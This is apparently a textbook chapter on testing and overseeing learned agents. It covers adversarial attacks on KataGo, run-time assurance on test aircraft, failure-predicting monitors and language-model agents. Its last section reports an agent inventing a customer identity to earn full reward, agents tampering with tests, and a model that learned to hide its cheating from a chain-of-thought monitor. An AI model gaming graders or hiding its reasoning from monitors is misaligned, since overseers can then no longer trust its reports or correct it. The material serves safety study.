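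The bound also assumes that situations come up as often in use as they did in the tests. An opponent who looks for the agent's weaknesses breaks this assumption, because a situation that arises once in a billion ordinary games can then arise in every game.

### Training an opponent against one program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a Monte Carlo tree search uses the network to look ahead. Visits per move, the number of times the search walks down its tree to choose a move, measure how much KataGo searches.

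KataGo learned by playing against itself. In theory, an idealized form of self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, so Go programs ought to be unusually hard to trick. Professionals and enthusiasts had also used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, none of them had exploited the weaknesses the researchers later found.

They trained the opponent as follows:

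1. The opponent starts with a random network and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learns only from its own moves, since the aim is to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
2. During its own search, the opponent predicts KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network. For this, an attacker has to be able to run the network on any position but doesn't need to see its weights.
3. The first games are against an early, weak version of KataGo that does not search. Whenever the opponent wins often enough, the researchers switch to a later version or let KataGo search more.

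Training the first opponent took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the opponent won 99.9% of the games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the computer rules KataGo was set to use. After the researchers prohibited early passes, this opponent lost all 1,000 of its next games.

They repeated the training against the corrected program, this time using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The new opponent found a weakness that has nothing to do with passing, so it also works against the original program:

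| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Searching more helps KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, one move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The last two figures could each be off by more than ten percentage points because they come from 50 games, but the opponent would still win more than half the time.

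### Why the opponent is not a better Go player

The trained opponent that beats KataGo loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting the program to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, which the opponent then surrounds and captures. For most of such a game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Extra search doesn't help the opponent beyond about 600 visits, which also suggests that it doesn't win by looking further ahead.

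People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since repeated the attack against KataGo and four other programs.

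The trained opponent itself transferred less well to other programs, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It still predicted replies with KataGo's network, so it repeatedly mispredicted these programs' moves, whereas a person who has understood the idea can adapt.

### Three defences and new opponents

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original opponent had lost all 50 test games against a KataGo network using just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

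In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence again, after more than twice as much training of this kind, and two other defences. In the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an opponent to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that opponent. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself. In the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

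They then trained new opponents against each defended program. One result in the table, the 27%, comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's own summary.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
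| Nine rounds | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| | Long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences increased the compute needed for a successful attack, but new opponents still beat each of them, often with little compute. The one that won 81% of games after the nine rounds used less than 5% of the compute that went into the program it attacked.

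In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The network had trained with this rule and even receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

All the other attacks in the table are variations on the ring, differing in its size and in the stones around and inside it. A human player would find each about equally easy to stop. KataGo learned to win more than 95% of its games against each opponent it trained against, but did not learn the general idea that a ring can be captured. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes little compute and that a large enough collection of attacks might make a program safe. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to stop them.

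### Where the weakness comes from

KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network learns a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. The transformer experiment is evidence against convolution being the cause. Even the original opponent, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. The transformer was a weaker player, needing 32,768 visits to reach the level of top humans, and the researchers don't rule out that a much deeper one would withstand the attack. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a network that combines convolution and transformer designs against the ring attack, and Tseng and colleagues describe such a hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable.

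Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one and broke it in the other. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed strongly. Training on attack positions changed the same channels in a similar way. An engineer therefore knows where to look, but not what the network calculates wrongly. The researchers who studied the Sokoban agent edited its activations to see whether its moves changed. The same test on these channels would show whether they cause the misjudgement.

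Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play itself is the problem, because a program that plays only against its equal may never meet the positions it misjudges. Both Go teams suggested training against a varied population of opponents instead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this idea limited support. It reports that in the fighting game Street Fighter, two population methods, league training and PSRO, produced agents that were harder to exploit than an agent trained without an opponent. A newly trained exploiter still learned to beat all of them more than half the time. That threshold is far below the 97% of games KataGo lost, but it shows that none of the agents had reached an unexploitable strategy.

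Finding a wider variety of attacks more efficiently would help both testers and defenders. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which keeps a varied collection of situations in which an agent does badly and alters them to find worse ones, without training an opponent.

### Predicting where an agent will fail

Most failures of a robot or a car come from an unlucky combination of circumstances, not from an opponent. Uesato and colleagues search for such combinations with the failure predictor introduced in the first section. Their program draws many starting situations at random, runs the agent only in the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails.

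To see why the predictor can learn from weaker versions of the agent, suppose a situation's risk is its difficulty multiplied by the agent's weakness. The predictor can then learn the difficulty from weak agents. It can rank situations by risk without a measure of the finished agent's weakness, because that number is the same for every situation.

For the humanoid, random testing would have taken 77 hours on average to find a fall in the median case. The predictor found one in six minutes, after 70 minutes of training. Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the situations in which the agent had failed during training. In the median case, this method took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, compared with 110,000 for random testing and 33 for the predictor. It found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents, because that agent had learned to handle the repeated situations, though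 it still failed in others.

### Recovering the true failure rate

A tester who deliberately picks dangerous situations will see far too many failures. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each run a weight. If situation x occurs with probability P(x) in ordinary use and q(x) in the test, the estimated failure rate after n runs is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ W(xᵢ) c(xᵢ), with W(x) = P(x) / q(x),

where c is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

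Suppose one trip in 1,000 begins with the robot right beside the pillar, and the robot then collides 10% of the time. From every other start it arrives safely, so its true collision rate is 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. A tester runs 2,000 trips and starts half of them beside the pillar. About 100 end in a collision, a raw rate of 5%. Each of these trips has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

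100 × 0.002 / 2,000 = 0.0001,

which is the true rate. Ordinary testing would need a million trips to see as many collisions.

The method can go wrong if the tester misjudges which situations are dangerous. A trip from any other start has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5, or about 2. If the robot occasionally collides on such trips, a single collision would add 0.001 to the estimate and make it eleven times as large. More likely, none of the 1,000 trips would end in a collision, and the estimate would be slightly too low. If the tester never tried other starts, running more trips would not correct the error.

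Uesato and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing situations in proportion to the square root of the predicted risk, so situations that look fairly safe still get some tests. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, their method needed 15,000 episodes for the humanoid, compared with 510,000 for random testing, and 750 for the simulated car, compared with 11,000. They could check the method's estimates because they knew the true rates from separate random tests of up to 20 million episodes. A developer who needs the method can't repeat this check, because it requires the tests the method is meant to avoid.

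### Dangerous moments in ordinary traffic

The starting situation may determine much of what happens to a humanoid that only has to stand, but in traffic, other drivers can create danger at any moment. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) therefore trained the simulated cars around the car under test. These cars normally drive like the people in recorded traffic data, but at selected moments a learned policy makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in front of the car under test.

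Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this task because almost every moment in traffic is harmless and gives the policy no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues estimate at each step whether a crash is possible within a short time, such as the next second. They delete the steps where it is not from the training data and join the rest together. In a demonstration where the surrounding cars only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the steps. The policy then learned to cause more crashes, while the same algorithm trained on all the data made no progress.

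To find the weight of a test drive, we now divide the natural probability of the manoeuvre at each moment by its probability in the test, and multiply these ratios together. Suppose a driver would naturally cut in at a certain moment once in 1,000 times, and the policy raises this to once in five. If the driver cuts in and the policy leaves all other probabilities at their natural values, the drive has a weight of 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005.

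On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of 400-metre test drives in the trained traffic, about 20,000 times as often as in natural traffic. After weighting, the estimated crash rate agreed with the natural rate of 1.58 per 10 million drives. The mix of crash types and the impact speeds also agreed. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 190 million drives in natural traffic, enough for about 30 crashes, but only about 91,000 in the trained traffic. The trained traffic also gave an accurate estimate for a second driving program without retraining.

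The researchers then tested a real car on two tracks, feeding its computer virtual traffic as if it were real. The estimates settled after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, whereas testing in natural traffic would have required more than 20 million drives on each. These results are harder to trust than the simulated ones because nobody can drive a real car millions of times to confirm them.

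### What a search cannot rule out

A successful search proves that a failure exists, and anyone can replay the game or the crash. An unsuccessful search may mean that the agent is robust or only that the search was too weak. After the nine rounds of training, one new opponent won only 4% of its games at 4,096 visits and stopped improving. A team that had trained only this opponent might have concluded that KataGo was nearly safe at that number of visits. But another opponent won 42% of its games against the same network, even at 65,536 visits.

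Similarly, during the rounds, three of the intermediate networks seemed more robust than the final one because the opponents trained against them won less often. Tseng and colleagues think these opponents got stuck during training, since the last opponent beat all three networks. There is no general formula, comparable to the 3/n bound, for how much confidence a trained opponent's failed search should add.

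In Go, the simulator is the game itself, so every win in training is a real win. A traffic simulator leaves things out. Feng and colleagues vary the surrounding cars and the shape of the road, but not the weather. They expect that the method could include weather, given enough recorded data, and Michigan Engineering (2023) quotes Feng as hoping to test medical robots and aerospace systems in the same way. For each of these extensions, the tester would first need to know how often every event occurs naturally, because the weights depend on those frequencies. If the simulator can't produce a skid on ice, the test never includes one, and no weight can add it to the estimated crash rate.

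## Monitoring and taking over in flight: neural-network pilots on test aircraft

An agent that passes every simulated test may still encounter conditions in flight that the simulator left out. Engineers who put learned agents on real aircraft therefore assume that the network could issue any command at any moment and rely on other components to keep the aircraft safe.

This arrangement is called run-time assurance. An untrusted controller, here the neural network, normally flies the aircraft. A monitor watches the aircraft's state and usually the network's commands as well. When a switching rule applies, a trusted backup takes over, which may be a simple control program or a human pilot. The safety argument depends on the monitor, the rule and the backup, which are usually much simpler than the network. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time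 Assured Neural Network Control*, keep these parts completely independent of the network, so a fault in the network can't disable them.

Shields do a similar job for a finite list of actions. For an aircraft's continuous controls, engineers work with its equations of motion instead.

### Taking over before the limit

Suppose a network is flying a jet over a test range where it must stay above 1,500 metres, and it dives at 100 metres per second. The backup pulls up, which slows the descent by 20 m/s every second. On the way to level flight, the aircraft loses

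v² / 2a = 100² / (2 × 20) = 250 metres.

If the backup takes over only when the aircraft reaches 1,500 metres, the aircraft will descend to 1,250 before levelling out. If switching takes half a second, the aircraft loses another 50 metres, so the switch has to start at 1,800 to keep the aircraft from dropping below 1,500.

Even that is slightly too late, because the network is still flying during the half second. If it increases the descent rate by 10 m/s every second, the aircraft loses about 327 metres in total. The monitor has to allow for the worst the network could do before the takeover.

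For a gentle descent at 50 m/s, the same worst-case calculation gives only about 102 metres. A fixed trigger at 1,602 metres would be too low for the dive, and one at 1,827 metres would interrupt many harmless descents. The rule therefore has to depend on both altitude and speed. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same problem for two aircraft in formation, where the rear one may still be at the minimum safe distance but closing so fast that nothing can prevent a collision.

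After a takeover, a switching system returns control to the network as soon as the danger has passed, while a latched system keeps control until some further condition is met, such as a pilot's approval. If the network still commands a dive when a switching system returns control, the aircraft will dive again and may repeatedly descend and recover just above the altitude floor.

### Changing a command as little as possible

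A filter avoids these abrupt changes by adjusting the network's command only as far as safety requires. Hobbs and colleagues base theirs on a control barrier function h, as the Verona group did for its aquatic drone. For the dive, h can be the height left over after the hardest possible pull-up:

h = d − v² / 2a,

where d is the height above the floor. At 300 metres above the floor and a descent of 100 m/s, h is 50 metres. A command u is acceptable in state x if

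ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero and must not fall. Further inside, h may fall, and the more spare height there is, the faster it may fall. Among the acceptable commands, the filter picks the one closest to the network's command u_des by minimizing ‖u − u_des‖².

In the example, let u be the upward acceleration and let α(h) be 0.5h. Then ḣ = v(u/a − 1), and the condition becomes

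u ≥ a (1 − 0.5h / v).

Suppose the network wants to steepen the 100 m/s dive with an acceleration of −5 m/s².

| Height above floor | h | Lowest acceptable u | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 m | 400 m | −20 m/s² | −5 m/s² |
| 450 m | 200 m | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 300 m | 50 m | 15 m/s² | 15 m/s² |
| 250 m | 0 m | 20 m/s² | 20 m/s² |

At 650 metres, the filter does not restrict the network's commands. At 450 metres, it lets the network continue the dive but not steepen it, and at 250 metres it commands the full pull-up. The filter intervenes earlier than a switch would, but more gently.

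The guarantee holds only if the aircraft can pull up as hard as the filter assumes. If a heavily loaded aircraft manages only 15 m/s², it needs 333 metres to level out, and the filter will have let it descend too far. Barriers can also conflict, for example when the aircraft has to pull up from the floor while another aircraft is directly above it. Then no command satisfies every condition, and the filter needs something else to hand control to.

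Barrier functions can enforce deadlines too. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use them to make a learning agent visit a moving charger on time. Suppose a drone has 60 seconds left and the charger is 200 metres away, moving at up to 1 m/s, so the drone may have to fly up to 260 metres. At 6 m/s against a 1 m/s wind, this takes 52 seconds, so the drone can explore for 8 seconds before it must set off. The method assumes that the agent can move in any direction immediately, which is roughly true of a small drone but not of a jet. Yüksel and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

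### From simulated dogfights to a real jet

In 2019, the US defence research agency DARPA started a programme called Air Combat Evolution (ACE) to develop agents for dogfights, in which aircraft fight within sight of each other. A year later, several teams' agents fought in simulated F-16s, and the winner beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, five to nothing according to Defense News. But the agents had not yet learned the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the jet, or the training rules that pilots follow in practice combat. An agent can win in a simulator by ignoring these restrictions, so the score didn't show how well it would fight under them.

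The real aircraft was the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The US Air Force Test Pilot School operates it. In December 2022, four developers flew different agents on it against simulated opponents. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the team saved a year or more by skipping a planned phase with smaller aircraft. The team had no major problems but found some differences from the simulated results. The news site The Aviationist counts 12 flights that month, shared between ACE and an Air Force Research Laboratory programme for longer-range combat.

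In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reports for the Air Force that by September 2023 the X-62A had made 21 test flights and the team had changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month, the aircraft flew against a human-piloted F-16 for two weeks. The agents started with defensive manoeuvres and then attacked, sometimes nose to nose.

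### The pilots and the safety trips

Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor it and switch between agents. They could disengage the agent at any time, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, a pilot would have had just over a second to notice a mistake and correct it before a collision.

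The aircraft also has an automatic safety system that dates from the late 1990s. According to The Air Current, it monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controller, stabilizes the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Typical quantities to monitor are airspeed, the load on the wings and how fast the control surfaces move. The limits are well within what an F-16 can withstand, so the pilot has room to recover.

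The engineers left this system unchanged when they installed the agents. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every flight therefore counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. His claim is about the whole aircraft, including its trips and pilots. It would hold even for a badly trained agent if the trips always worked and the pilots could handle hazards the trips didn't cover, such as the other jet.

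A human backup also has to keep paying attention. A safety pilot who trusts the agent too much may stop watching closely, and a long run without problems makes this more likely. DARPA has put sensors on pilots in jet trainers to measure their physical responses and estimate how much they trust an agent.

### New tests in 2026

In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced tests of an agent that evades missiles. The company trained it on billions of simulated missions, and students at the school flew it through more than 100 test points on the X-62A. The students also evaluated new monitors that compare an agent's behaviour in flight with its behaviour in simulation. Such a monitor could detect that the agent is in unfamiliar conditions before the aircraft nears a limit, but the company has given no figures for how well the monitors work.

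Two more tests followed in April. In the earlier dogfights with simulated opponents, a computer supplied the target's position. For HAVE HEAT, the agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38, a training jet. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. This was a harder test than a simulated target because real sensor data is noisy and incomplete, as New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* points out. The New Atlas article also notes that a safety pilot is on board for all of these flights.

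In the parallel test, HAVE HOLIDAYS, the team flew another company's agent and tried stricter safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users. Kohler's official account, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, gives no results for these rules.

### What a few dozen flights prove

If a single, unchanged agent had flown 21 flights successfully, that would show with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 13% of flights. The actual record is weaker evidence about any one agent, because several agents flew and the team changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines of software per flight. The Aviationist also found it unclear whether Lockheed Martin tested its missile-evasion agent in a single sequence or revised it between flights.

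The 27 intercepts would similarly give a bound of about 10.5% if they were independent and all successful. If success depended mainly on conditions that stayed the same throughout a flight, such as the weather, the intercepts would count as only eight trials, raising the bound to 31%. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls the intercepts successful but doesn't give the number of attempts.

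Officials have also declined to reveal how often the X-62A beat the F-16. The published accounts omit the number of safety trips and how often agents broke training rules. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the agents flew well by themselves or needed frequent correction. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that in May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force flew in the X-62A at more than 550 miles per hour while an agent controlled it. The flight showed official confidence, but a single flight adds little evidence.

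The tests show that engineers can install a learned agent in a fighter, revise it quickly and fly it without an accident as long as other systems limit it. Engineers try to determine separately, before the first flight, whether those systems are adequate.

### Hazards outside the network

Hobbs and colleagues analysed a proposed flight test before anyone had built the system. A network trained by reinforcement learning would steer a wingman aircraft into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a human. A barrier-function filter would keep the wingman at a safe distance and inside the test range. The test aircraft's own safety trips and a safety pilot would provide further protection.

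The team used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats people, software and machines as controllers that exchange commands and feedback. For each signal, the analysts ask what happens if a controller sends it in the wrong situation, fails to send it, sends it too early or too late, or stops it at the wrong time.

In *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, Bowers and Thomas illustrate the method with the automatic landing of a drone. The drone's software estimates the crosswind at the landing site from how much the drone drifts at altitude. It concludes that the wind is too strong and aborts the landing, although the drone is almost out of fuel. The operator has a report that the wind on the ground is fine, so they expect the drone to land and don't order a forced landing. All the equipment works as designed, but the software and the operator have different information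 about the wind.

For the formation flight, Hobbs and colleagues list 14 common causes of danger. At least eight could arise however well the network flies, including lost GPS, icing, broken radio links and a pilot who loses consciousness. Several can also undermine the filter. If the data link freezes for two seconds while the wingman approaches the lead at 50 feet per second, the filter overestimates the distance by 100 feet and may allow an approach that it should block. The barrier function is still mathematically correct, but the filter is applying it to an outdated position.

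The analysts therefore require the lead aircraft to check its measurements before sending them and the wingman to check them again when it receives them. All the values in a report must come from the same moment. If the wingman's estimate of the lead's position becomes too uncertain, the wingman must follow a contingency plan, which somebody has to write for each such case.

The pilot or engineer may also have to redraw the boundary of the test range during a flight. If the new boundary is too close, no command can keep the aircraft inside. Because of the analysis, the team added a check that rejects such a boundary before it reaches the filter. They also wrote down the assumption that the safety pilot is flying whenever the boundary changes.

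Safety systems can interfere with each other too. The pull-up in the altitude example loads the aircraft to about 3 g. Safety trips set to 2.5 g would interrupt the recovery and leave the pilot with an aircraft still diving. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the filter to stay within the limits of the trips, but do not specify how large the margin should be.

The filter doesn't enforce some rules, which are left to the network and the pilot. For example, the wingman should avoid the turbulent air behind the lead and stay where its pilot can see the other aircraft. The developers plan to train the network to follow these rules. The safety pilot has to know that the filter doesn't enforce them, or he might wait for it to make a correction that he has to make himself.

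### A drone with no pilot on board

The XQ-58A is a large jet drone. In July 2023, agents trained by deep reinforcement learning flew it for the first time, controlling its roll, its throttle and the load on its wings. Bowers and Thomas describe a safety approach in three parts:

- **The drone:** It clips each command to a permitted range and disables the agent if speed or altitude goes beyond a limit.
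- **The agent:** Its developers train it to stay within the limits, and it disables itself if it exceeds them.
- **The test team:** A remote pilot can disable the agent at any time and must do so if a limit is broken. The team also discusses possible unsafe behaviour before each flight.

When the drone disables the agent, it levels its wings and nose, holds its speed and gives control to the remote pilot. Bowers and Thomas treated the agent as a black box that could do anything, asked whether these protections would always be enough, and found three gaps.

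The drone checks each command separately and ignores earlier ones, so it can't prevent unsafe combinations or sequences. If the agent alternates between hard left and hard right, the drone may swing more and more violently even though each command is within its permitted range. A barrier function could catch some of these cases because it takes the drone's motion into account.

The team also couldn't easily change the altitude and speed at which the drone disables the agent. To test this protection, they would have had to approach the real limits. It would have been safer to set a higher floor temporarily and test the protection there.

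The remote pilot could see that autonomy mode was on, but the agent was not always in control in that mode. A pilot who is wrong about this may wait for the agent to correct a problem or take over unnecessarily. Because the fault is in the display, better training of the network would not fix it.

Bowers and Thomas call the approach "effective but imperfect". Because the drone's design was already fixed, the team could compensate for some gaps only by adding procedures, which tend to be cumbersome. They recommend doing the analysis during design. The analysis took 11 days over three sessions, which is little compared with the effort of redesigning an aircraft.

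### Monitors that learn to predict failure

A fixed limit has a clear meaning, but engineers need to know in advance which quantity to limit. In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) instead train a monitor to recognize how failures develop. Their method needs only the agent's Q-values.

The monitor first groups similar states by dividing each Q-value by a number d and rounding up. If d is 5, a state with Q-values of 12 and 18 goes in the same group as one with 14 and 16, because both give 3 and 4. A state with 9 and 18 gives 2 and 4, so it goes in a different group. For cart-pole, this reduced about 425,000 recorded states to 1,659 groups. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then estimates the probability of a violation from the groups the agent has visited so far.

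The forest also produces an interval around its estimate,

p ± 1.96 σ / √m,

where p is the average prediction, σ is the spread of the individual trees' predictions and m is the number of trees. A cautious monitor raises the alarm when the upper end of the interval reaches 50%. A more reluctant one waits for the lower end. Zolfagharian and colleagues tested both rules on 1,000 episodes of three tasks. In mountain-car, a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill without crossing the opposite edge of the track. The second column gives the results for the cautious rule.

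| Task | Violations predicted | Average warning, cautious | False alarms, cautious | Average warning, reluctant | False alarms, reluctant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain-car | 132 of 132 | 74 steps | 2 | 51 steps | 1 |
| Cart-pole | 99 of 99 | 105 steps | 11 | 83 steps | 0 |
| Highway | 40 of 59 | 3 steps | 46 | 3 steps | 38 |

The monitor worked very well on the two simple tasks. On the highway, it missed almost a third of the collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false. It sometimes warned only one step ahead, which helps only if the backup can avoid the collision in that time. Counting how often the agent visited each group improved the predictions later in a drive, but raised false alarms under the cautious rule to 67.

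Another limitation is that the interval measures how precisely the forest has averaged its trees, not how likely the forest is to be wrong. Suppose the trees predict a 47% chance of a violation on average, with a spread of 0.3. With 100 trees, the upper end of the interval is 52.9%, and the cautious monitor raises the alarm. With 400 trees, the upper end is 49.9%, and the monitor raises no alarm, although the extra trees add no new information about the agent.

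False alarms become a bigger problem when agents fail less often. The agents in these tests failed in 6% to 13% of episodes. If an aircraft's agent failed on one flight in 1,000 and the monitor had the same false-alarm rate as in cart-pole, there would be about 12 false alarms for every real failure. Each false alarm could end a test or require a pilot to take over at an awkward moment.

The monitor also needs examples of failure to train on, and it had more than 200 in each task. For an aircraft, nearly all of them would have to come from a simulator. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) pairs the monitor with a method that searches for failures before deployment, which could supply more varied examples. Even so, an agent can fail in a new way while its own estimates still predict success. KataGo's network typically put its chance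 of winning above 99% until shortly before it lost its ring of stones. A monitor that used only those estimates and had not been trained on such a loss would probably have given no early warning.

SMARLA can either stop the agent or ignore the input when it detects a group that was absent from its training data. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose to ignore these groups, which were rare in their tests. In an aircraft, an unfamiliar situation would be a good reason to hand over control, so it is safer to add a learned monitor to fixed limits than to replace them with one.

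### Assurance cases and regulators

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Hobbs and colleagues are using their hazard analysis to build one. The main claim might be that the wingman will not hit the lead aircraft. It could rest on a proof that the filter keeps the aircraft apart, measurements showing that position reports are accurate enough, and simulator trials showing that the pilot can take over if the filter fails. The main claim depends on all three, so the proof about the filter can't make up for inaccurate position reports.

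The main attraction of run-time assurance is that the argument may not need any claim about how often the network makes mistakes. But the case for the X-62A depends on a pilot in the cockpit. An aircraft without one needs a backup that works when the radio link fails, and flying straight and level until the link returns may not be safe in a dogfight.

Military test flights don't have to meet civil certification rules, which Europe is still developing for AI. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, drafted in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning in AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA will extend them to reinforcement learning later. A second proposal, due in 2026, is to apply the general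 framework to specific areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*).

Reinforcement learning does appear in a separate draft, the proposed third issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, which also considers operations in which the human user is far away or absent. An EASA (2026) paper for a September conference still lists it as a proposal. A developer who wants to certify a learned pilot in Europe therefore has draft guidance but no finished rules for reinforcement learning.

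Pilots' representatives may resist such rules. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association's objection to "black box" systems whose decisions people can't understand or track. Run-time assurance limits what the network can do but doesn't make its decisions easier to understand, so it doesn't resolve this objection.

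## Language-model agents: readable reasoning, written rules and checks on actions

Many language models now write out their reasoning in plain English before they act, and developers train them by reinforcement learning to write software, book flights or handle orders. The pilots' objection to "black box" systems seems to apply less to these agents.

### From predicting text to taking actions

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it tools, which are programs that the model calls by writing a command in a fixed format. The task then fits the terms of an MDP:

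- state: the history of text, including instructions, messages, tool calls and their results
- action: the next message or tool call
- transition: the reply or tool result that comes back and extends the history
- reward: a score from a grader, which is a program or another model that judges the outcome

In a common form of training, the model attempts the same task several times, and the developer makes the actions from above-average attempts more likely. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 point each, and the others earn nothing. The average is 0.25, so training strengthens every action in the two successful attempts with a weight of 0.75 and weakens every action in the others with a weight of 0.25. If a successful attempt skipped an identity check, training also makes skipping the check more likely, unless the grader looks for the omission.

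*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The customer did not want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted this invented identity. The run still earned the full point, because the grader gives 1 point if the company's database ends up in the right state and 0 otherwise.

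Most of the methods described so far don't work on such an agent. No program can list the states to compute a shield, because a history of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms, compared with the 10²⁰ rows that the lidar robot's table would have needed. Nobody knows the transition probabilities either, because they include the probability of every reply a customer might write. The transformers in this year's verification competition have at most 76,000 parameters, while GPT-OSS-20B, the larger of the two models that Sah and colleagues tested, has about 20 billion and is still small for a language model.

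### Training can make the reasoning less informative

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before it answers or acts. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this text along with the tool calls and look for signs of trouble. Unlike a probe, a monitor doesn't need researchers to choose a concept in advance. But a model doesn't write down everything it computes, and training can change what it leaves out.

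Suppose a coding agent can pass a test by repairing a program, which works in 40% of attempts, or by tampering with the test, which always works. A passed test earns 1 point. The developer adds a monitor that reads the chain of thought and deducts 1 point if it mentions tampering.

| Behaviour | Average reward without monitor | Average reward with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the program | 0.4 | 0.4 |
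| Tamper and mention it | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |

The penalty removes the reward for tampering that the agent reveals in its reasoning, but hidden tampering still earns more reward than honest work. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found this effect in 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. When they penalized a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks, it learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning but kept cheating at a significant rate.

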